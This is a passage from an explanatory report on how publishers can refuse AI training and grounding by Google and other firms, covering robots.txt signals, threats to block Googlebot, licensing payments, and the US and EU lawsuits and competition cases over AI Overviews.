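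Google's software for reading robots.txt discards any line it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson, so a site can publish a preference on any of these lines without Google ever processing it. Kelley avoids the problem by putting the preference on a "User-Agent" line, which every crawler can already read. Companies still have to write software that acts on it, but the file needs no new format.

Kelley's proposal is an individual IETF draft, which has no official standing. Anyone can submit one, and people submit over 1,000 a year. The AIPREF group might adopt Kelley's draft, merge it into its own or do neither. Cooper thinks the group's decision may hardly matter, because publishers will use whatever signal the largest AI and search companies read.

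### What each company has promised

None of the companies had started to honour the signal when they announced their support, and their plans differ.

| Company | Planned start | How it will treat the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | As a refusal of training; grounding has a separate setting |
| Google | Early 2027 | As a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site's robots.txt names Google-Extended |
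| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | As a refusal of training; it hasn't explained what happens if the rules for GPTBot conflict |
| Anthropic | No date | Kelley says it has begun to build support |

Microsoft's plan will let publishers decide separately, for each page, whether Microsoft can use it to train AI and whether it can ground AI answers in it. Google combines these into one choice outside Search. A blogger will be able to refuse training on a recipe but allow grounding, or do the reverse. A middle option keeps a page available to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but withholds it from the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses. None of these choices affects whether Bing lists the page.

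Some publishers could unintentionally allow grounding during the changeover. Microsoft currently treats two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on both training and grounding, but will stop on 1 March 2027. Sasson reports that Microsoft will ignore the old tags across a whole site as soon as it detects either of the new preferences there. Because the new system allows grounding by default, a blogger who adds only the shared no-training signal could let Bing's AI answers use recipes that the old tags had kept out. From 15 December, Microsoft will offer sites that still use the old tags a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, its dashboard for site owners.

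Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that all the promises are voluntary. They also don't cover every company that crawls for training. Meta runs a training crawler but isn't one of the four firms, so a publisher that wants to refuse training by Meta still needs a separate rule or a network block.

### Why the recipe stays in AI answers

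Google's plan appears in a statement by John Mueller, who advises site owners on Google Search, quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. If a site refuses training through the policy token and doesn't mention Google-Extended, Google will act as though the site had disallowed Google-Extended. Suppose the blogger's robots.txt contains only this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
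Allow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot fetches the lentil soup recipe, and Google adds it to the search index. Because the file disallows training and contains no group for Google-Extended, Google does not train future Gemini models on the recipe, including those that write AI answers in Search. Google also stops using the recipe to ground answers in the Gemini apps, which the blogger may not have expected from an entry with "training" in its name.

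The recipe can still appear in an AI Overview, because a model can summarise it without having trained on it. Google-Extended doesn't cover grounding in Search, so the shared signal doesn't either. The blogger would have to separately change the Search Console setting that Google uses for grounding.

The signal may not override a publisher's existing rules for Google-Extended. Mueller says the company-specific controls will keep working alongside the signal, and Google plans to apply the signal only where a site hasn't specified Google-Extended. If the blogger disallowed Google-Extended for the recipes folder in 2024 and now uses the signal to refuse training on the whole site, Google may keep following the older, narrower rule. A blogger who explicitly allows Google-Extended in order to stay in the Gemini apps presumably also permits training at Google, since one control covers both.

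Cooper considers the lack of a matching signal for search a missed opportunity. Google and Microsoft together have nearly the whole search market, and the AIPREF group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. The companies could have offered sites a simple way to accept search and refuse training in the same file.

That still wouldn't settle how AI answers can use publishers' pages, which many publishers care about more. The group has tried to define a category for uses other than training, under names such as "AI use", "inference" and "grounding", but its members still disagree about what it should include. Until they agree, publishers have no shared robots.txt rule for keeping their pages out of AI answers and have to use each search company's own control.

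## Publishers that withhold content from Google, and the question of payment

The opt-out setting and the no-training signal both leave a site in Google Search. In the summer of 2026, the heads of several large publishers talked openly about leaving Search or charging Google for access. None is reported to have blocked Googlebot since. Google can usually replace one publisher with another, so a publisher that leaves on its own loses far more than Google does and can't ask much for coming back.

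### Blocked, limited or only considered

The Wall Street Journal reported on 21 July that USA Today, Politico, Reuters, People Inc., The Economist and Reddit were reconsidering their dealings with Google. A day later it corrected the article's traffic figures, which came from Semrush. The Journal had originally reported that Business Insider lost more than 85% of its Google search traffic in a year, and it corrected the figure to 31%, according to PPC Land.

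| Publisher | Position in 2026 | Method | Visits from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | Considering | Full block | Down 28% in a year |
| People Inc. | Considering, but "not now" in August | Full block | 21% of all visits |
| Reuters | Considering | Block on its consumer news site only | Down 35% in a year |
| Politico | Staff have discussed it | Registration wall on free articles | Down 20% in a year |
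| The Economist | Not considering leaving Google | Possibly Google's opt-out setting | No figure |
| Reddit | Announced a test for the fourth quarter | Login for all readers | About half of all visits in late 2025 |

The declines in the last column are rough. USA Today's is 28% when comparing twelve-month averages, but 18% when comparing June 2026 with June 2025. Politico's 20% is a June-to-June figure. A decline also doesn't show how much a publisher still depends on Google, which determines how much it would lose by leaving.

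Nobody in the table has fully blocked Googlebot. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* mentions publishers that have opted out of Google Search but names none, and Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported on 30 July that no publisher considering a block had gone through with it. Exploding Topics' *Publishers move to block Google crawlers as AI search surges* checked eight large publishers and found that six refused Google-Extended and none fully blocked Googlebot. People was one of the two that allowed both. Its owner was therefore talking about blocking Googlebot, the most damaging option for a publisher, although it had not refused Google-Extended there, which Google says does not affect ranking.

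### What the publishers have done since July

The firmest threat came from Mike Reed, chief executive of USA Today Co., which also owns the Detroit Free Press, The Arizona Republic and the British newspaper group Newsquest. "It's time to take a stand and say enough is enough," he told the Journal, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026). He said he would turn off Google's access if search traffic kept falling. Adweek had reported on 8 July that the company might leave within six to twelve months, which means between January and July 2027.

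USA Today Co.'s other plans suggest that it wants to sell its content rather than withhold it. In August it was testing ways to reformat articles for AI bots in the hope of winning licensing deals (Guaglione, 2026, *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*). Zack Zerndt, its director of search product, told Digiday earlier in the summer that his team was looking for places in Google's results that other publishers were giving up, so the company was preparing to gain from the kind of withdrawal its chief executive was threatening.

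USA TODAY has a good deal to lose. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $519.2 million, 48% of it (about $249 million) digital. Only part of the digital revenue depends on visits from Google, because it includes subscriptions.

People Inc. publishes People, Better Homes & Gardens and Travel + Leisure. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told the Journal that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table". Two weeks later he told investors that the company was "clearly not turning this off now", as Tobitt (2026) reported in *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*. Google supplied about 21% of visits to the company's 19 core brands in the second quarter, down from roughly two-thirds at the peak. A full block would therefore put a much smaller share of visits at risk than it would have a few years earlier, which helps explain why Vogel can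 now discuss the idea at all.

Vogel also said he would like to keep People Inc.'s work out of AI Overviews and AI Mode but couldn't in the US without leaving Search. Google removed that obstacle on 31 August by making the Search Console setting available worldwide.

Reuters and Politico have considered narrower measures. Both earn much of their income from business customers, so they could block Google from their free news pages and keep most of their revenue. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters' digital business, told Digiday that Reuters was continuously weighing the trade-off, and that publishers that rely heavily on search would probably decide differently.

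A registration wall, the option Politico's staff discussed, requires readers to log in before they see an article. A crawler can't log in, so it gets only what the publisher shows without a login, perhaps a headline and a few lines. Google can still list the page but has little text to base an AI answer on. The wall works only if the publisher applies it to Googlebot too. Many publishers with paywalls let Googlebot read the full article so that it ranks well, and Google can then use that copy in AI answers. Some smaller publishers already use registration walls. The technology site 404 Media, for example, asks readers to register for free and tells them it writes for people, not AI scrapers.

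Reddit has gone furthest among the six. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit planned to test a version open only to logged-in users from the fourth quarter of 2026, partly to stop AI companies from scraping its discussions. Reddit also expects the change to improve its advertising. The test comes at a bad time for Reddit's traffic. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that visits from search fell by over one million a week in October, and that Reddit's daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter.

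### What happened to publishers that blocked

No one has measured what a large publisher loses today by blocking Googlebot. The nearest precedent is from 2014, when the German publisher Axel Springer restricted Google's access to try to get licence fees. Its visits from Google collapsed and it gave in within two weeks, according to Digiday. In Spain the same year, publishers tried to make Google pay for links, and Google closed Google News in the country.

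The best recent evidence concerns other companies' AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman found that weekly visits to news publishers fell 7% after the publishers blocked these crawlers. Some of the lost visits could have been bots, which traffic counts may include, so they also looked at a panel of American households. They found a fall of about the same size there, though that estimate is imprecise. They suspect that readers saw the publishers' names less often in chatbots' answers and so visited less often directly. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. PPC Land also cites a 23.1% fall, which seems to come from an earlier version of the same study.

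Blocking Googlebot entirely would probably lose a publisher much more traffic, because it removes the ordinary links as well. It would also affect readers who already know the publisher. A head of search at a news publisher told Digiday that many people reach its site by typing its name into Google.

### Why leaving alone is weak

Suppose the food blog and one rival are the only good sources of lentil recipes. In this invented example, each earns $1,000 a year from visitors Google sends, and Google earns $5,000 from advertisements beside the same searches. If the blog blocks Googlebot, most of its readers go to the rival, and Google writes its AI answers from the rival's recipes. The results are slightly worse, so Google loses a little revenue.

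| | Blog earns | Rival earns | Google loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Blog leaves, rival stays | $0 | $1,700 | $50 |
| Both leave | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |

The blog would lose $1,000 by leaving, and Google would pay at most $50 to get the blog back, so Google has no reason to take its threat to leave seriously.

If both sites leave, Google loses $2,500 a year and the sites lose a combined $2,000, so Google has a reason to pay. If they stay out for three months and Google then agrees to pay each of them $500 a year, each site will have lost $250 in visits and will recover it within six months of the agreement.

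During those three months, either site could let Googlebot back in and earn about $425 while the other earned nothing. Whatever the rival does, the blog makes more money that quarter by staying in Google, and the same is true for the rival. Economists call this a collective-action problem. The two would do better by holding out together, but each does better still by staying in Google while the other holds out. With thousands of recipe sites instead of two, enough would probably stay to keep Google's loss small.

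Some evidence suggests that other sources fill the gap. Sam Michelson's firm, Five Blocks, studied 44 news sites and their visibility in eight AI engines. Editor and Publisher's *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions* summarises his view that blocking rules may influence which sources appear when a publisher's reporting is missing.

Publishers also have different interests, and those gaining readers from Google have little reason to join a boycott. In the Journal's corrected figures, Google traffic rose by about 16% at The Guardian and 15% at the BBC, while it fell by 44% at The Washington Post.

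### Withdrawing together, and content that is hard to replace

Even a joint withdrawal by news publishers might hurt Google less than the example suggests. In a test that removed some EU news publishers from its results, Google found no change in its search advertising revenue and a 0.8% drop in use, Search Engine Roundtable reported in March 2025. If a boycott had the same effect, the $2,500 in the last row would be close to zero and the publishers would have almost no bargaining power.

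One reason for caution about the test is that Google ran it while paying European publishers for news previews, so it had an interest in a low figure. News searches also carry few advertisements, and a temporary test can't show whether people would gradually switch to another service if the news disappeared permanently. Advertising revenue also doesn't measure what news contributes to the accuracy of AI answers.

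The Search Console setting makes it easier for publishers to act together. A site that opts out gains visits only if the AI answer disappears, so if all the suitable sources opted out together, each would gain even if Google paid nothing. A site that opted out would still have to worry that too few others would join, but no longer that a rival would abandon the group for a quick profit. Too many sites would have to opt out to remove an AI answer about lentil soup, but three newspapers might be enough if they were the only ones at a court hearing and nobody rewrote their reports.

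A publisher whose content Google can't replace has a stronger position even when it acts alone. If the blog's departure cost Google $1,500 instead of $50, Google would lose more than the blog did, and a fee of several hundred dollars would leave both better off. Reddit is the closest example. The Columbia Journalism Review describes it as the top-cited domain in AI-generated answers. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and Reddit shut out other search engines, as 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported.

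That agreement ends soon, and the two companies have been negotiating a renewal. Reddit also has a lot to lose. The fee is $15 million a quarter, under 2% of Reddit's $847 million in advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If visitors from Google generated even a tenth of that revenue, they would be worth more than five times the fee.

### Limits from competition law

Publishers can't simply agree to leave Google together until it pays. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, which can include a joint boycott meant to raise a price. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Court ruled this way even though the lawyers were small sellers and the buyer was a government. British and EU law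 contain similar prohibitions.

Each publisher may still decide for itself whether to leave, even after seeing a rival do so. Publishers can also generally lobby a regulator together or work on a technical standard. But without an exemption, they can't safely promise one another to stay out, which would solve the problem in the example.

In some places, publishers can lawfully seek payment through collective licensing. EU publishers have a specific right over online use of their work, and collecting societies can negotiate for many of them at once. Google has agreements covering more than 4,000 publications in 20 EU countries, some reached through such societies, according to its *Providing more data about news results in the EU* (2024). Payment depends partly on how often Google displays a publisher's site and how much advertising revenue Google earns on pages that show news previews. These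 licences are for previews in search results, and the formula would pay little for news if few advertisements appeared beside it.

### What Google pays publishers

Google has paid news publishers for years, mostly to display their work in its own news products. In October 2020 it committed $1 billion over three years to News Showcase, in which publishers choose and package their stories for Google News (Fortune, 2020). That averages about $333 million a year worldwide. Press Gazette puts Google's income from online advertising in the UK alone at £20 billion a year or more.

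Deals for AI came later. In July 2025 Google was looking for about 20 national news outlets for a pilot project, according to Bloomberg's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025). In December Google named partners including The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Times of India. Stein and Zaidi describe the features being tested as audio briefings and AI overviews of articles on the publishers' Google News pages, neither of which is an AI answer in Search. Google also arranged for The Associated Press and other agencies to supply real-time information to the Gemini app.

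The Financial Times joined in February 2026. *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the deals apparently involve cash for extended rights to display articles and for delivery of content through APIs. PPC Land reports that by July, Google had a programme paying more than 200 publishers for access to their content for AI.

Google's terms may be less generous than its list of partners suggests. In *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing*, a report for The Information, Gehan wrote that Google was "tightening the screws" on news publishers. According to PYMNTS's summary of the reported conditions, *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, a publisher that joins the pilot might have to let Google train models on its work. One that refuses would eventually lose the annual fee it now gets for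 appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end that programme. If a publisher that now gets this fee joined the pilot, the new payment would partly replace the fee, and Google would gain wider rights.

In June 2026 Google published a policy paper on AI that treats training and grounding differently. Google defends training on public web pages as legal, so it offers controls but accepts no general duty to pay. For grounding, Google says it is testing ways to work with sites that make AI answers more current and accurate. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, reads this as an admission that the old exchange is no longer enough. That may be right, but in a pilot Google still chooses whom it pays and how much.

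### Charging per crawl and paying per answer

Cloudflare has tried to build a market in which publishers don't each have to negotiate their own deals. Under its first model, AI companies paid each time a crawler fetched a page. In July 2026 it moved towards paying publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*).

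Whether publishers are paid per fetch or per answer matters because a company can fetch a page once and use it many times. Suppose a crawler fetches the lentil recipe four times in a month, and an AI service uses it in 2,000 answers. At an invented price of one cent per fetch, the blogger would earn 4 cents, while a tenth of a cent per answer would bring in $2. Under per-answer payment, a page that a crawler collects but nobody asks about earns nothing.

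Paying per answer is harder to enforce than paying per fetch. Cloudflare can count fetches and block crawlers whose operators haven't paid, but it relies on AI companies to report which pages a model used in an answer. Somebody also has to decide how much each source contributed. In July, Cloudflare also announced a tool that would let sites charge bots for each request, but at that point customers could only join a waiting list.

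Neither model easily reaches Google, because a site that turned Googlebot away for not paying would start to disappear from Search.

### Deals with other AI companies

Google's rivals began buying news earlier and more widely than Google did. OpenAI has licensed work from Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), according to ContentGrip's *Google is now courting news publishers for AI training*. Perplexity has a partnership programme that includes the Los Angeles Times and The Independent. Meta has signed agreements with CNN, Fox News and USA Today, according to The Keyword's *Google tests AI-powered article overviews with publishers*.

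Time has found a different source of income in helping advertisers place text that human readers never see but AI crawlers might collect, in the hope that chatbots and AI Overviews will repeat it. If the practice spreads, publishers may have a commercial reason to keep admitting crawlers, though users may also have reason to trust AI answers less.

### Whether visits are payment enough

Google argues that it already compensates publishers by sending them visitors. In a 2020 blog post quoted by Travel Lemming, an independent travel site, it called crawling in return for free traffic a "fundamental fair exchange". Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, said in February 2026 that total referrals from Search had not fallen by Google's internal count. He suggested that some had moved from large publishers to newer sources. Data from the analytics company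 Chartbeat had shown visits from Google Search to publishers falling by a third worldwide in 2025, but Venkataraman argued that such data covers a limited set of publishers. Even if he is right, publishers that have lost visitors to other sites still supply content to Google and get less traffic in return.

Publishers answer that visits don't count as compensation for their content if they aren't free to withhold it. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, calls AI Mode "content theft", Fortune (2025) reported. Reed says his company, USA Today Co., gives its content to AI companies that have licences and blocks those that don't, and he would like to treat Google the same way. USA Today Co. has a deal with Meta, and Vogel's company has one with OpenAI. Both publishers can therefore sell to AI companies that would otherwise risk losing access.

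Google accepts part of this reasoning. In its June policy paper, it says that controls such as Google-Extended "enable markets to work" by letting site owners choose. By the same logic, there was no working market for grounding in Search while site owners could refuse grounding only by giving up their ordinary link or its description.

The publishers' case has been weaker since 31 August, because a publisher can now refuse grounding without losing most of its visitors from Google. But to be paid, a publisher also needs content that Google would find hard to replace. Google has been willing to pay Reddit $60 million a year, whereas for most recipes and much of the day's news it can use another page.

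## Lawsuits and competition cases in the United States and the European Union

Publishers that can't negotiate payment from Google can sue it or complain to a regulator. So far, they have lost in the United States. On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed two suits over AI Overviews, one by the magazine publisher Penske Media and one by the education company Chegg. A year earlier, in the government's search monopoly case, he had refused to make Google give publishers more control over AI uses of their content. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025. It doesn't have to prove everything the American publishers had to.

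### Competition law and copyright

Under competition law, a publisher has to show that Google dominates search, that it used this position to get content for AI on terms publishers couldn't refuse, and that competition suffered, not just that the publisher lost money. In the US, a private plaintiff also needs "antitrust standing", which means that its loss is of the kind the law exists to prevent and arose in the market where competition was weakened. A publisher that wins there can collect three times its losses and ask for an order changing Google's conduct.

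Even tripled, the damages wouldn't make a lawsuit worthwhile for the food blogger, whose site might lose $72 to $246 a month to AI Overviews:

```
$72  × 12 × 3 = $2,592
$246 × 12 × 3 = $8,856
```

An antitrust case costs far more than that. Small publishers therefore have to sue as a group, or hope that a large publisher or a regulator acts.

A publisher suing Google under copyright law has to show that it owns a protected work and that Google copied it, but doesn't have to show that Google has market power. In the US, Google would probably respond that the copying was fair use and so didn't need permission. A court would then weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much Google took and the effect on the work's market. EU law lets companies copy pages for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, for example in a machine-readable form. A publisher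 that wins can get damages and an order to stop the copying. For wilful infringement, a US court can award up to $150,000 per work if the owner registered it in time.

Copyright protects the way a recipe is written but not the facts in it. A food blogger may therefore have a claim if an AI answer repeats a paragraph of the blog's text, but probably not if it only says that red lentils need twenty minutes and no soaking. Google also copies the full text when it trains a model or grounds the model's answers in web pages. A publisher could challenge that copying instead, and a US case would then probably depend on whether the copying was fair use.

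Penske accused Google of abusing its search monopoly and, under state law, of unjust enrichment. It did not bring a copyright claim.

### What Chegg and Penske argued

Chegg sued first, in February 2025, claiming that Google's AI results used material scraped from Chegg's site and destroyed demand for its service (Fortune, 2025). Penske, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety, Billboard and more than 20 other titles, followed in September. It gets almost all its search visits from Google.

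Both companies accused Google of "reciprocal dealing", in which a company makes its customers supply something in return for a service they need. The Columbia Journalism Review explains that Google was allegedly making publishers supply content for AI Overviews in return for a place in search results.

Penske Media Corporation's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that publishers let Google crawl their pages in exchange for visitors, and that Google could add the condition that it also use the pages for AI because publishers can't replace it with another search engine. Microsoft and other AI companies, it argues, lack the power to impose this condition and have to pay for such rights.

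Penske said this harmed it both because Google paid nothing for the AI use and because the AI answers reduced the visits Penske had received in return for the search use. The unpaid licence fee would be a loss even if visits had not fallen, because it depends on what a willing buyer would have paid.

Google's main defence, which it put to the court in November 2025, was that neither company had alleged the agreement that a reciprocal dealing claim requires, according to *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025). Google also argued that US law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, and that AI Overviews are an improvement to Search rather than a separate product. Penske replied that it was objecting to the conditions Google attached to dealing with publishers, not to a refusal to deal.

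### The first ruling, in March 2026

Mehta dismissed a similar case on 20 March 2026, before he ruled on Penske's. Helena World Chronicle, which runs two news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, which runs 22 from Mississippi, had sued Google in 2023 on behalf of American news publishers. They wanted damages and the right to leave AI Overviews without dropping in the search results. They also wanted Google to get publishers' consent before training on their work, PPC Land reported.

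A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true. The publishers therefore lost without a trial and before they could use court procedures to obtain Google's internal documents, which might have included its data on clicks.

In his *Memorandum Opinion* for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta found that the publishers lacked standing to sue over the search market. They had described themselves as suppliers of content to Google. But if Google held back rival search engines, it directly harmed those rivals and the people who search. The publishers lost licence fees and advertising income in a different market, news publishing.

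The publishers had also described themselves as customers who bought search traffic with their content. Mehta replied that the traffic couldn't be both what they bought and what Google paid them. He found that they had bought nothing and had only put their pages online in the hope that people would click.

The claim that Google monopolised online news failed because of bad arithmetic. The publishers gave Google 66% of that market by counting all 767.8 billion visits to Google and YouTube in a year as visits for news. Mehta pointed out that this included people watching old music videos, and called the inference "utterly fanciful". The publishers answered that Google's lead was so big that it would still dominate after a correction, but it might not. The other sites on their list had about 396 billion visits. If one visit in twenty to Google and YouTube was for news:

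```
767.8 × 0.05 = 38.4 billion
38.4 / (38.4 + 396) = 0.09, or about 9%
```

On that assumption, the true share would be higher than 9%, because the 396 billion includes visits to Reddit and Facebook that also had nothing to do with news, but the complaint does not include enough information to calculate how much higher.

The publishers also claimed "tying", which means forcing customers who want one product to take a second one. PPC Land reports that Mehta considered AI Overviews part of Search, because otherwise every kind of search result might count as a separate product too. In a footnote he wrote that the Gemini chatbot "may very well be a separate product". That didn't help the publishers, who weren't buying Gemini, but another plaintiff might be able to use it.

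The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) concluded in April that this ruling hurt Penske's case but did not end it. Penske had better arguments on some points, such as defining separate markets for content licensed for AI, where publishers are clearly sellers. But it also claimed to be both a supplier of content and a buyer of search traffic, the combination that Mehta had just rejected.

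### The Penske and Chegg ruling

At a hearing in August 2026, Mehta sounded sympathetic to Penske. He said the situation "all seems really unfair" and that Google had built its product improvement "on the backs of the publishers". He also said that improving a product doesn't make a company immune from antitrust law. Search Engine Journal, which reported the remarks, thought they showed that Penske's case might survive. Its quotations come from Jason Kint, who attended the hearing and runs Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade body.

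About six weeks later, Mehta ruled that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The Japanese trade report *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) gives the reasons.

| Claim | What the companies alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | Google sends search visits only to publishers that also supply content for AI | Failed, because they showed no agreement |
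| Tying | Google forces AI Overviews on publishers that want to be in Search | Failed, because they didn't show that AI Overviews are a separate product |
| Attempted monopolisation | Google is trying to extend its power beyond search | Failed, because they defined the market too vaguely |
| State-law claims, such as unjust enrichment | Google keeps a benefit it ought to pay for | Ended without a ruling on their merits |

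The first reason matters most for the wider dispute. Google once called crawling in return for visitors a "fundamental fair exchange", but in court its lawyers called it a "vague historical course of dealing". According to *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026), Mehta wrote that the companies had shown only an expectation of traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". So even if Google broke the old bargain, as Olson argues, publishers can't enforce it as an agreement.

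Bryant summarises the ruling as saying that antitrust law doesn't apply to AI Overviews. That is broader than the reasons above, which mostly concern gaps in what Chegg and Penske alleged. A publisher with a written agreement, or a better-defined market, might do better. But Mehta did suggest that the problem may lie beyond antitrust law. He wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but that Congress or regulators might be better placed to help, according to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*

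An appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Because Mehta didn't decide the state-law claims, the companies could normally also try to bring those in a state court.

### Publisher controls in the government's search case

After Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies close to what publishers wanted. One would have let publishers refuse the use of their content product by product, so that a blogger could keep a recipe in the search index but out of model training. Another would have banned Google from making exclusive deals for publishers' content.

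Mehta rejected both on 2 September 2025, in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He accepted much of the publishers' complaint, writing that they were caught "between a rock and a hard place" because they need the visitors Google sends and have little choice about being crawled. He also wrote that a publisher could keep its content out of AI Overviews only by refusing to be crawled, but the nosnippet tag already kept pages out.

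He had two reasons for refusing to order an opt-out. The first was a lack of evidence, since the court had heard no testimony "from a single publisher". The News/Media Alliance had filed a brief describing publishers' losses, but a brief from an outside group isn't testimony. The government could have provided that testimony by calling a publisher as a witness.

The second reason was that an antitrust remedy has to fit the violation, and Google's treatment of publishers was not part of it. Google had broken the law through its contracts with phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers, which made it the default search engine, so more testimony about lost visits wouldn't have helped.

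Mehta also refused to prohibit Google from retaliating "in any form" against people who used their rights under the judgment, because an injunction has to specify what it forbids. A company that breaks a US injunction can be held in contempt of court, so judges want the wording to be exact. The UK order, by contrast, broadly bans Google from penalising publishers that opt out, and the CMA can explain that ban in guidance and ask Google for reports on it.

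The judgment may help publishers indirectly. Google has to share some search data with competitors and let them show its search results while they build their own technology. If one of those competitors grew large, publishers could more credibly threaten to leave Google. However, that growth would take years, and the judgment lasts only six years.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. The government wants to keep the monopoly finding but overturn Mehta's decision to let Google continue sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states have also asked the court to ban Google from paying for default placement, Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Neither demand would give publishers control over AI.

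Google wants the monopoly finding reversed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Penske and others built their cases on the finding, and without it publishers would have to prove Google's monopoly themselves. Even if the finding stands, they would still need to fix the faults Mehta identified.

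The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear oral arguments in the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision usually comes some months after oral arguments.

### The European Commission's investigation

The Commission opened its formal investigation on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. People who upload videos have to let Google use them this way, while YouTube's rules stop rival developers from training on them.

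The legal basis is Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Unlike a reciprocal dealing claim in the US, it doesn't require an agreement. The article also lists "unfair trading conditions" as an example of abuse, so the Commission can object to the terms themselves. US monopoly law mostly targets conduct that shuts out competitors, and a monopolist that only demands tough terms usually doesn't violate it. The argument that failed in Washington could therefore succeed with the Commission on the same facts.

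The Commission would still have to show that Google's terms are unfair, which isn't obvious because Google also sends readers to publishers' sites. Evidence that AI answers reduce this traffic would help, as would the prices other AI companies pay for content, which give some idea of what Google might have paid without its position in search.

The Independent Publishers Alliance, which represents smaller publishers, complained to the Commission in mid-2025, asking for an investigation and for temporary measures to prevent further harm. The European Publishers Council, whose members are large media groups, filed its own complaint in February 2026. Google said the Commission's investigation risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market.

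The Capitol Forum reported in an April 2026 headline that European regulators were considering opt-outs. The Commission doesn't appear to have reached a decision by early December, and it has no deadline. Before fining Google, it must send the company a formal statement of objections and consider the reply. Google could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding without finding that Google broke the law.

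Google's Search Console setting, available to EU publishers since 31 August 2026, gives the Commission less reason to order an opt-out. It doesn't affect YouTube, resolve the complaint about payment, or settle whether Google's terms were unfair from the arrival of AI Overviews in the EU in 2025 until the setting became available.

### France's fine over AI training

In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about negotiating with news publishers. Part of the fine concerned Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Google had trained Bard on news publishers' content without telling them or the authority. Until September 2023, it had also given publishers no way to refuse without affecting how their content appeared in other Google services.

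The authority could act because Google had broken a promise to be open with publishers about how it used their work. It didn't need to decide whether Google required a copyright licence for the training, and it left that question open.

The French case also shows that a competition authority can push a company to pay without setting the price. In 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith over payment for news previews, and in 2021 it fined Google €500 million for failing to do so. Those negotiations rested on a right that EU law gives news publishers over online use of their work, which a food blogger probably wouldn't qualify for.

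### What these cases could add to the UK order

The UK order doesn't make Google pay publishers, compensate them for past losses or use separate crawlers. The other proceedings could go further mainly by imposing these requirements.

| Proceeding | Position in early December 2026 | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Penske and Chegg suits | Dismissed on 30 September | Triple damages for the two companies, if a higher court revived the claims |
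| Helena and Emmerich suit | Dismissed on 20 March | Triple damages for news publishers as a group, if a higher court revived the claims |
| US search monopoly case | Publisher controls rejected; both sides appealing | More competition in search, but probably no direct rights for publishers |
| European Commission investigation | No decision apparent | A fine, and an order to change unfair terms, which might include negotiating over payment |
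| Copyright suits | Depends on the work and the use | Damages, or an order to stop copying without a licence |

A successful lawsuit would compensate a publisher for visits or licence fees it had already lost, whereas the CMA's order covers only what Google does from now on. The Commission could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but the money would go to the EU's budget. Publishers could then sue in national courts, using the Commission's decision as proof that Google broke the law, but they would still have to prove how much of their loss AI Overviews had caused.

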